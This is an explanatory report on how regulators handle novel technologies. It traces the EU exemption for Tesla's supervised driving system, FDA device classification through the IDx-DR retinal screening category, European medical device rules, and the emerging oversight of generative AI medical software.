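Tesla published its first results from European customers on September 1, covering more than 100 million kilometers of driving in five countries since April. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports 12 collisions with FSD and 627 in manually driven Teslas. Tesla put this at 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD, evidently after adjusting for the much greater distance driven manually. A standard 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 through chance alone. Even the low end would favor FSD, but the interval does not account for drivers choosing when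 to use it.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens* that seven outside road safety researchers examined the studies Tesla had given to European authorities, and none found proof that FSD saves lives.

Tesla had also used worse statistics in a presentation it sent to Swedish regulators in April, where it claimed that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Kirkham and Mannes explain in *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* that this compared Tesla crashes serious enough to trigger an airbag with an American crash rate that included much milder ones. It also compared Teslas with the average American vehicle, which is much older. RDW said it did not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. The Norwegian road authority reviewed the Dutch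 data and told drivers that Tesla's published statistics made the cars look safer than that data did.

The public cannot check RDW's conclusion, because RDW has refused to release its test results or explain how it evaluated them, citing trade secrets. Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024, though RDW says it makes its own decisions about what to withhold. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason the details could not be public. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that emails obtained by Reuters also show that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a €365,000 bill.

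### Objections from ETSC and national governments

In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC argued that Tesla should have to show that the system has safety benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires, and that the system should not introduce new risks. The demand for added benefits goes further than Article 39, which only requires Tesla to show equivalent safety. But RDW had said that using the system correctly improves road safety, so it was fair to ask for evidence of that.

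On new risks, ETSC cites two open American investigations into FSD. One concerns whether the system notices and warns the driver when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and the other traffic violations such as running red lights. Users have also posted videos of the system crossing solid lane markings on Dutch roads. In a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC asked RDW whether it had known of the investigations and how it had tested for overreliance after weeks or months of use.

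ETSC also objects to the procedure, and this objection does not depend on whether Tesla's collision figures are right. Because Article 40 requires the Commission to adapt the rules after an authorization, a vote on one company's product effectively decides whether hands-off driving in cities becomes normal across Europe. The committee meets in private, and outside groups have no formal way to take part. ETSC wants a public discussion before any vote.

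National governments have been more concerned about speed. In the version RDW approved, a driver could set the system to go up to 50% above the detected limit, or 120 km/h where the limit is 80. The justification was that the system might misread a limit and drive too slowly, and that a car strictly obeying the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also lets drivers speed intentionally, which is already very common in Finland. Sweden raised the same issue. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system in its current form, citing speeding and inadequate checks on the driver's attention.

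Finland viewed the system positively overall, and Traficom said it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. Traficom still had doubts about particular conditions. The system overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills block its cameras' view, although Tesla warns in its own manual that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves. Traficom also asked what would happen if the car suddenly lost stability on a slippery road while the driver's hands were off the wheel.

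### National recognition and the postponed vote

Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, as ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reported in May. Belgium and Denmark had joined them by September, and in November Italy became the twelfth member state where the system is legal.

Traficom had expected the vote on EU-wide approval in October, but disagreement over speeding delayed it until December at the earliest. The December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th, and later to the 15th, according to *Tesla FSD : Bruxelles repousse encore au 15 décembre la réunion* (San Vicente, 2026).

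The 12 countries may not all vote for EU-wide approval. Estonia accepted the Dutch approval but had not decided how it would vote. Germany had not accepted it, but its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said in October that Germany would push for EU-wide approval. The states in favor must represent 65% of the EU's population, so Germany and France matter far more than several small countries that already allow the system.

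German support followed talks in September, in which Bilger's ministry and Tesla agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Tesla also offered to call it Tesla Assisted Driving, since the ministry considered the old name misleading, as Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, explains. Jakobi lists these and other changes that Tesla made to win over the regulators:

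| Feature | Version approved in April 2026 | Version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Maximum setting above the speed limit | 50% | 10%, returning to zero each time the car starts |
| Hands on the wheel | Not required while the driver is attentive | Required above 130 km/h |
| Warnings for inattention | Original timing | Earlier |

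The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on November 10. On December 2, Jakobi reported on a letter in which the Commission said everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. The December 15 agenda is the first to list a possible vote.

### What the procedure has changed

The European car already differed from the American one before these negotiations. American drivers can choose among five driving styles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max," which exceeds the speed limit most aggressively. European drivers instead got a setting that adapts the car's speed to traffic and the adjustable percentage above the limit. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, Tesla did not have to negotiate any of this before release.

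All the changes in the table concern the system's name, its settings and how it supervises the driver. None required different cameras or a different kind of neural network. So far, the exemption has let Tesla keep a basic design that did not fit Regulation 171, while regulators have restricted what drivers can do with it.

Regulators are responsible for only part of the delay. Tesla has been developing the system since 2020 but approached RDW only in late 2024. Since April, anyone with a suitable car in a country that accepts the Dutch approval has been able to use the system. Finland had not yet accepted the approval in June and saw limited urgency in doing so, because only about 6,500 of its 2.7 million cars could run the system.

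RDW had accepted the 50% speed setting after a year and a half of testing, but objections from other countries in the months after April brought it down to 10%. This second review improved safety, although nobody has measured how many crashes the change will prevent. If Tesla's collision figures are roughly right, the wait has also caused some crashes that the system would have avoided, though it may have caused very few if the figures mainly reflect where and when people choose to use FSD.

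The Article 39 exemption has worked well enough to put a system that fitted no approved category on the roads of 12 countries. It is less suited to a product delivered by software update. If approval is refused, the article still allows countries to register cars built under the provisional approval, but it has no specific provision for a driving feature that Tesla has added to cars people already own.

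## Medical devices: the highest risk class until a lower one is found

A carmaker whose technology fits no European category has to ask for an exemption. US law instead puts new kinds of medical devices in class III, the highest and most demanding of three risk classes. A device falls under this rule if nobody sold its kind before May 28, 1976, the day the Medical Device Amendments became law. FDA's *Classification of the Oropharyngeal Electrical Stimulator* (2026) explains that this happens without any action by the agency and "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device." The device stays in class III until the FDA moves it to a lower one.

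General controls, such as registering a device and reporting injuries, apply to all three classes. Most class I devices need no review before sale. For class II, the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, and usually reviews each product before sale. A class III device generally needs premarket approval, the agency's most stringent review.

The federal rules in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* put the letter chart used for eye tests in class I. A mouthpiece that cools the mouth to prevent painful inflammation started in class III because nobody had sold one before 1976. The FDA moved it to class II in October 2022, and the agency's *Classification of the Intraoral Cooling Device* (2026) lists tissue damage, leaks and discomfort among the risks. Class III therefore contains devices that the FDA has not yet assessed as well as devices that it considers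 dangerous.

### The three routes to market

A maker can reach the American market by comparison with a predicate, by De Novo classification, or by premarket approval. Some software falls outside the legal definition of a device and needs none of them. For everything else, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker checks whether the product belongs to a type that the FDA has exempted from review. If it does, the maker can sell it under the controls for that type.
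2. If not, the maker looks for a predicate, a device legally on the market that does not itself require premarket approval. It files a comparison called a 510(k), after a section of the law. If the two devices have different intended uses, the comparison fails.
3. If the intended use is the same, the FDA compares the technology. Where the technology differs, the agency asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If they do, the comparison fails. If they do not, and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, the FDA clears it.
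4. If no predicate exists, or the comparison has failed, the maker can request De Novo classification. The FDA grants the request if general and special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Its decision creates a new category in class I or II.
5. If those controls would not be enough, the device stays in class III and the maker applies for premarket approval, with clinical studies of its own. For the first device of a kind, the FDA also consults an outside panel.

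Step 3 depends on which questions a device raises, and devices that raise the same questions can have different answers. For example, two programs that use different neural networks to read the same kind of scan both raise the question of how many cases they miss. A program that retrained itself after every patient would probably raise a new question, because good trial results would not show that it still worked a year later.

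Congress created the De Novo route in 1997. At first, a maker could apply only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) submission. A 2012 law let makers apply directly if they knew that no predicate existed. The agency is supposed to decide within 120 days, but its decision took 469 calendar days for the cooling mouthpiece and 150 for the oropharyngeal stimulator, which treats swallowing problems. Those totals may include time the FDA spent waiting for the companies to answer questions.

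Once the FDA has classified a device through De Novo, other makers can use it as a predicate. De Novo is thus both an exception route and a procedure for amending the list. It requires only one company's application, rather than legislation or, as in vehicle regulation, a vote by a committee of governments.

### IDx-DR: how one product became a category

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if untreated. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a regulatory consultancy's web page reproducing the FDA's summary of the case, dates the De Novo request to January 12, 2018. The FDA granted it 89 days later, on April 11.

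The company, IDx, had tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and expert graders judged those without seeing the software's results. Both methods produced a usable result for 819 people:

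| | Disease, according to the experts | No disease, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of 198 sick patients, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 healthy patients, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below the threshold. Another 35 participants had no complete expert grading, and if all of them had the disease, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%. The FDA accepted the remaining risk partly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch a missed case. It also noted that people with diabetes are supposed to see an eye specialist regularly.

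The FDA named the new category "retinal diagnostic software device." It covers prescription software that uses "an adaptive algorithm to evaluate ophthalmic images" in screening for retinal diseases or conditions. The category is much broader than the product, since it isn't limited to diabetic retinopathy or to a particular camera. IDx could market IDx-DR only for diabetic retinopathy, in adults not already diagnosed with it, and with the Topcon NW400 camera.

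The category's special controls determine what every later maker must prove, but they set no minimum accuracy. A maker must measure sensitivity, specificity and two related figures under realistic conditions, report the statistical uncertainty, and test how much the results vary with the user and the camera. It must also document the algorithm, plan for cybersecurity, warn users against screening for other diseases, and write a protocol stating how large a technical change must be before it could affect safety.

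Some of these conditions reflect how IDx-DR works. Clinic staff with no imaging experience take its photographs, so the FDA required a training program and a study of whether the training helps. A later product with a camera that aimed and focused itself would still need both. The wording entered the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2022, almost four years after the decision, but the category was in use well before then.

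Eyenuk, a California company, was the first to follow. No predicate existed when it began the trial of its EyeArt system, so it designed the trial to support a De Novo request. The FDA granted IDx's request first, and Eyenuk filed a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate. Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces the comparison of the two devices. EyeArt used different algorithms and Canon cameras. It gave a result for each eye rather than one for the whole patient, and it had an additional output for vision-threatening disease. Eyenuk argued that these differences did not change the intended use or raise new questions of safety, and that its clinical data supported them. The FDA cleared EyeArt in August 2020.

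By July 2026 the FDA had authorized products in the category eight times, as Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists. They came from four companies:

| Product | Company | Authorized | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | IDx, now Digital Diagnostics | April 2018, June 2021, June 2022 | Topcon NW400 in the first two versions |
| EyeArt | Eyenuk | August 2020, June 2023 | Two Canon models in the first version |
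| AEYE-DS | AEYE Health | November 2022, April 2024 | A tabletop camera, then also a handheld one |
| iPredict-DR | iHealthScreen | July 2026 | iCare DRSPlus |

The handheld version of AEYE-DS shows the clearest change in how people can use such a product. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, it was the first fully autonomous system of its kind the FDA cleared for a portable camera. The category did not prevent this, but each maker still has to show that its software works with the specific camera it uses.

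The newest product, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, stays closer to the original, IDx-DR. In the comparison attached to its clearance letter (FDA, 2026), iHealthScreen describes almost every feature as equivalent, including the angle of the photographs and the number per eye. Because it used the predicate route, iHealthScreen knew in advance what it would have to prove, and it had eight years of precedent to cite. But the review took 220 days, more than twice as long as the De Novo decision on IDx-DR.

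All eight authorizations are for diabetic retinopathy, even though the category allows software for other retinal diseases. This may be because diabetes is common and screening for it is established practice. It may also be because a maker that targets the same disease as IDx-DR can copy its trial design and wording.

### How AI devices reached the market

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that it has authorized, going back to 1995. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), a software vendor's analysis, sorted the entries by the prefix of their submission numbers. On September 5, 2026 the list had 1,614 entries:

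| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a predicate (510(k)) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

Radiology accounted for 76.2% of the entries. The FDA warns that its list is incomplete, because it finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. A device whose summary never mentions AI could be missing.

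Peer-reviewed counts from earlier dates are similar. IntuitionLabs cites a *PLOS Digital Health* analysis of 1,357 devices up to December 2025, 78% of them in radiology. A study in *npj Digital Medicine* of authorizations from 1995 to 2024 found that 84.4% of the devices used images as their main input. Only 33 of those authorizations dated from the first two decades. By comparison, the FDA authorized 86 AI devices between April and June 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

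Two of those 86 came through De Novo. One classifies brain scans of people with Parkinson's-like symptoms, and the other helps doctors assess burns by predicting whether they will heal. Innolitics notes that every later entrant in either category will have to meet that category's special controls, as Eyenuk and the others did after IDx.

The 96% figure shows that AI companies that reach the market nearly always find a predicate, so the automatic class III rule seldom leads to a full approval. It is much weaker evidence that the system produces copies of old devices. In the retinal category, seven of the eight authorizations (88%) used a predicate, although the first product was new and its competitors wrote their own algorithms. Any new category that attracts followers will show the same pattern, with one De Novo decision and then a growing number of 510(k)s.

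Some entries also cover the same product. The *npj Digital Medicine* study counted 1,016 authorizations but only 736 unique devices. When a company's update to its own product needs a new clearance, it usually adds another 510(k) to the total. IDx-DR, for example, has one De Novo entry and two 510(k) entries.

If a company removes an unusual feature so that its device matches a predicate, the clearance looks like any other on the list, and if the company abandons the device, there is no entry at all. The 96% figure could therefore occur whether the effect on design is strong or nonexistent.

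The concentration in radiology is just as ambiguous. Each new clearance gives the next radiology company another possible predicate, which makes the field easier to enter. But hospitals also store large numbers of digital scans, which would attract AI developers under any rules.

The predicate route constrains intended use more tightly than other features of a product. EyeArt could differ from IDx-DR in its algorithms, cameras and outputs because it did the same job. A product with one narrow task is easy to compare with another that has the same task, but a program meant to report anything abnormal on any scan would be hard to match with a single predicate. The route therefore probably favors narrow products, though the counts alone cannot confirm this.

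A *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 AI devices found that roughly half had no reported clinical performance study. In the *PLOS Digital Health* analysis, only 3 of the 1,357 devices had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. IDx-DR is unusual among AI devices because it had a trial in the clinics where people would use it. But even that trial measured whether the software detected disease, not whether fewer patients lost their sight.

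### Changing the algorithm after sale

The FDA's system was built around hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to submit a new 510(k) for a cleared device or a supplement for an approved one.

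This change rule gave early AI companies a strong reason to sell locked algorithms, which stay fixed until the company releases a new version. If a program kept learning from the patients it examined, its behavior would drift from what the FDA had reviewed, and the maker might have to file repeatedly.

The definition of IDx-DR's category contains the word "adaptive," but the FDA's summary describes improvements that the company would make and test, and doesn't mention software that learns by itself in the clinic. IDx gave the agency a protocol specifying how much change would require a new clearance. The company later went back to the FDA twice. According to 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*, the review in 2021 took 181 days, and the one for version 2.3, which ended in June 2022, took 269.

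The FDA proposed a remedy in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker includes the plan in its original application, and the agency reviews them together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes in it without filing again. Under the final guidance for AI devices, issued in August 2025, a plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety and performance.

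Suppose the maker of a retinal screening program expects to support a second camera and retrain the algorithm on its pictures. The plan would name the camera, the test images, and the sensitivity and specificity that the retrained version must reach. Under the plan, the maker could release the new version only if it met those figures, and would tell users what had changed.

A plan can cover only improvements that its writers thought of. If researchers invent a better kind of neural network a year after clearance, the maker can adopt it without a new filing only if the plan already allows for such a change and the device remains safe and effective. The maker also cannot use a plan to turn a test for diabetic retinopathy into one for glaucoma, because clearance depends on having the same intended use as a predicate.

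This gives the FDA more control than an authority would have under the Dutch proposal for AI in vehicles, because the FDA reviews the specific changes, and the tests for them, in advance. The drawback is that the maker has to predict how its product will develop.

Few makers have used the option so far. Innolitics found that records for 12 of the 86 AI devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, mentioned a change control plan. There appears to be no count for the whole list. Research cited by IntuitionLabs also found low adoption among devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 but could not determine why. Many companies still go back to the agency when they change a device. In the same quarter, makers obtained 12 "special" 510(k)s, a form of clearance for changes to their own devices, for changes to features such as outputs and patient populations.

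### Europe: a class for every purpose

The European Union has no automatic class III. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker works out the class of a product from a set of rules about its purpose and the harm it could do. Rule 11 covers software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It rises to class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could lead to death or an irreversible deterioration.
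- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other medical software is in class I.

The first program with a given purpose therefore gets the same class as later ones. Software that fits no other class goes into Class I, the lowest, whereas the American default is the highest. Makers of Class I devices can generally declare their own compliance. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an organization, often a private company, that a national government has designated to assess devices.

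Few diagnostic programs can stay in class I. In a literature review, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, Svempe (2024) found that the regulation moved most medical software up to at least class IIa. Whether a program belongs in class III can also be disputed. Missed retinopathy can cause permanent blindness, which seems to be the irreversible harm of class III, but one could argue that the disease is slow and a later test would probably catch it. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) report in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* that, in practice, software that makes a diagnostic claim is mostly in class IIa or IIb.

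In a review, Svempe reports a concern that some makers will remove or limit features to keep their software in a lower class. The category would then directly affect design, but Svempe describes this as a possibility and does not count any cases.

A European maker can also compare its product with an existing one. This lets the maker of a lower-risk device rely on clinical data about the existing device instead of running its own trial, but it doesn't affect the device's class. The regulation lists software algorithms, which companies keep secret, among the things to compare. Official guidance says that comparing what the algorithms do and how well they perform is enough, but Svempe doubts that an outsider can do this properly for AI. For class III devices, the maker needs a contract that gives it full access to the other company's technical documents. Eyenuk needed no such contract to use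 its competitor's device as a predicate in the United States.

Software updates also cause trouble in Europe, because the maker has to involve the notified body when a change could affect safety or performance, and the regulation does not say exactly which changes those are. Under guidance for older devices during the transition to the new rules, bug fixes and added languages are minor changes, but a changed algorithm is significant. Svempe considers this a particular burden for AI products, whose algorithms may change often.

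Certification is slow. Azamatov and colleagues report that medical devices took an average of 19 to 22 months to go from application to certificate in a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Svempe notes that 86% of certificates had taken more than 13 months in a March 2023 survey of notified bodies.

MedTech Europe's survey was voluntary and covered devices of all kinds, and the group's members want faster procedures. The times are also not directly comparable with the American times for retinal software, because European certification includes an audit of the company's quality management system. Still, 19 months is much longer than the roughly seven that iPredict-DR took.

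Much of the European delay is administrative and adds nothing to the evidence that a device is safe. For large companies, the survey found a median wait of about six months between the application and the start of the review, and roughly another four between a positive recommendation and the certificate.

The European Commission has responded with binding time limits that apply from February 25, 2027. Notified bodies will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 to audit the quality system, 90 to assess the technical documents, and 20 to make a decision and issue the certificate. The total is 260 days, not counting a limited number of permitted interruptions. The limits do not come with more staff for the notified bodies. From 2028, each body must publish its median time from application to certificate every year, and the share of its work finished within the limits.

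## Generative AI in medicine and the edge of the device definition

A program that screens retinas for diabetic damage does one job, and the FDA can put it in a category written for that job. Generative AI produces new text, speech or images in response to almost any request. Its best-known form is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A patient can ask the same chatbot about a rash, an insulin dose and chest pain, though its maker may not have planned for any of these questions.

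Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." The same model can therefore be part of a device in one product and free of device rules in another.

### Why a language model is hard to classify

Device classification starts from intended use, and a language model has no single intended use. A company can state a narrow purpose for its product, but users may take the conversation beyond that purpose after a few questions.

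The output also varies. When IDx tested its retinal software, every usable result was either right or wrong about one disease. A conversation has many more possible results. If a patient could give five meaningfully different replies at each of ten turns, there would be 5¹⁰ possible conversations, or nearly 10 million. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that such tools can also answer similar prompts differently. A conversation that went well in testing might go badly the next time.

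Many companies build their products on another company's model. The FDA's change rule assumes that the maker decides when to change a device. If the supplier updates the model, a medical app may behave differently even though its maker has not changed the code.

Generative products also lack an obvious predicate. Unless the maker can find an older device that does some narrow part of the job, the product needs De Novo classification or premarket approval.

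### What the FDA has authorized

The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA still had not authorized one.

Even so, at least one cleared product seems to contain a language model. UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, the company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language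 model.

A doctor first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice, text or hand, and the app calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. If the patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

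Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the device maker's patents that the language model handles only the conversation, turning speech into structured facts for the dosing software. If so, the main danger is a misheard number, since the model does not choose the dose.

This division let UpDoc use an earlier insulin calculator, d-Nav, as its predicate. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes, but no clinical study. Under its change control plan, the company can add languages or support for carbohydrate counting without a new filing, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

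The two accounts may differ because they are based on different criteria. UpDoc's regulated function is calculating a dose, and the part that does this is not generative.

RecovryAI is developing a chatbot for patients recovering from surgery, starting with hip and knee replacements. In March 2026 the FDA gave it breakthrough designation, a status for devices that address serious conditions and might improve on existing care. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA's reviewers during development but not permission to sell, as Intelligibberish's blog post *FDA Grants Breakthrough Status to Post-Surgery AI Chatbot* (2026) points out. RecovryAI wants a new class II category, which later makers of patient chatbots could use, much as Eyenuk used the category that IDx created. The FDA has also given the designation to tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays and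 to one that analyzes pathology images.

Some generative products have reached patients without authorization through a pilot called TEMPO. Under the pilot, the FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, for selected companies whose devices serve patients in a Medicare payment program for chronic disease. The companies must collect and report data on how the devices perform. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

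Becker's Behavioral Health reports that two of the first four participants in the TEMPO pilot use generative AI. Cadence Solutions helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and Limbic offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics expects companies to use their pilot data to support a later 510(k) or De Novo request. TEMPO is an exception that lets a product reach patients before it has a category, but only patients in one payment program.

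### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public to answer by October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

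The FDA would rate the risk of each software function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving general information, through directing someone toward an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA's examples show how the scales combine:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
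|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A function's position would determine how much evidence its maker needed, so the category would depend less on the maker's wording. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The agency would also assess realistic conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions.

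In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to use them only for managing risk and setting evidence requirements. The Chamber fears that a grid would become an unofficial classification system with strict cutoffs, so that manufacturers "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk." It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not explain how the grid relates to device classes I to III, or which functions count as devices.

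The second proposal borrows from medical training, where examiners do not test doctors on every case they might meet. The FDA reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device that way either. Makers would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through benchmarks covering up to ten abilities. These include recognizing emergencies, staying within scope when a user tries to manipulate the product, asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure.

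The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the software on old patient records, or in a clinic with the software's outputs hidden from staff. Trained actors might play patients, or clinicians might judge the software's answers in real cases. The FDA would require a prospective study, which follows new patients, for only some devices. Where a question has no single correct answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician.

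This could make much broader categories possible, because a maker would show general skill instead of accuracy on one task. The Chamber objects to that and wants tests of specific tasks within a defined intended use. It argues that the word "competency" implies a humanlike general ability. The approach depends largely on whether good results on a sample of cases predict good results on the rest. Licensing boards make that inference about people, but a language model can answer a hard exam question and still fail at something any doctor would find easy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers also question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

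For products built on another company's model, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file. The developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, its training data, its known failures in health care and how updates would be announced. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file would make evidence easier to share without creating an approved category of models. The FDA recognizes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

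The proposal with the largest practical effect may be to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. A maker might periodically rerun the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. This would suit a product whose underlying model changes, because the maker would keep checking that the device still belonged in its category.

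Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favors this exchange. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted, but only after patients have encountered them.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a campaign by groups representing doctors and hospitals to make developers, not clinicians, responsible for how these devices perform. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting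 after sale, while industry groups opposed any universal requirement. If industry keeps to that position, the FDA will find it hard to justify asking for less evidence before sale.

### How software stays outside device regulation

The discussion paper covers products that are already devices, but many developers would rather not make a device. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, certain decision support for clinicians, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Device law permits these kinds of software by default.

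Clinical decision support has to meet four criteria to qualify:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

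The first criterion keeps image-reading AI under device regulation, and the third does the same for patient products such as UpDoc and RecovryAI's chatbot. The fourth is hard to apply to a language model, which can cite a guideline for the doctor to check but may not have based its answer on that guideline. A developer therefore has good reason to build a tool for doctors that finds and quotes sources, even if the same model could advise patients directly.

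The FDA's guidance can create further incentives. Its 2022 guidance on decision support generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, while software that offered a list of options could qualify for the exclusion. This gave developers a reason to show several options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA removed that reason in January 2026, when it revised the guidance and said it would not enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

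Wellness products stay outside the device definition by making claims about healthy living that are unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyzes users' data and gives personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA also moved the wellness boundary in January 2026, when it revised its guidance. The previous July, it had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, about a feature that estimated users' blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA regarded measuring blood pressure as inherently connected to diagnosing disease. The revised guidance accepts some noninvasive blood pressure estimates as wellness features if, among other conditions, the maker does not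 offer them for diagnosing or managing a disease. Such a feature could change legal status without changes to its sensor or software.

A research label offers a much narrower exemption. Makers of laboratory diagnostics can supply products marked "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The label does not protect a company that sells the product for patient care. Testing an unapproved device on patients normally falls under separate rules for investigational devices. UpDoc's approach went through this kind of research stage in a randomized Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin between 2021 and 2022, about three years before the FDA cleared the app.

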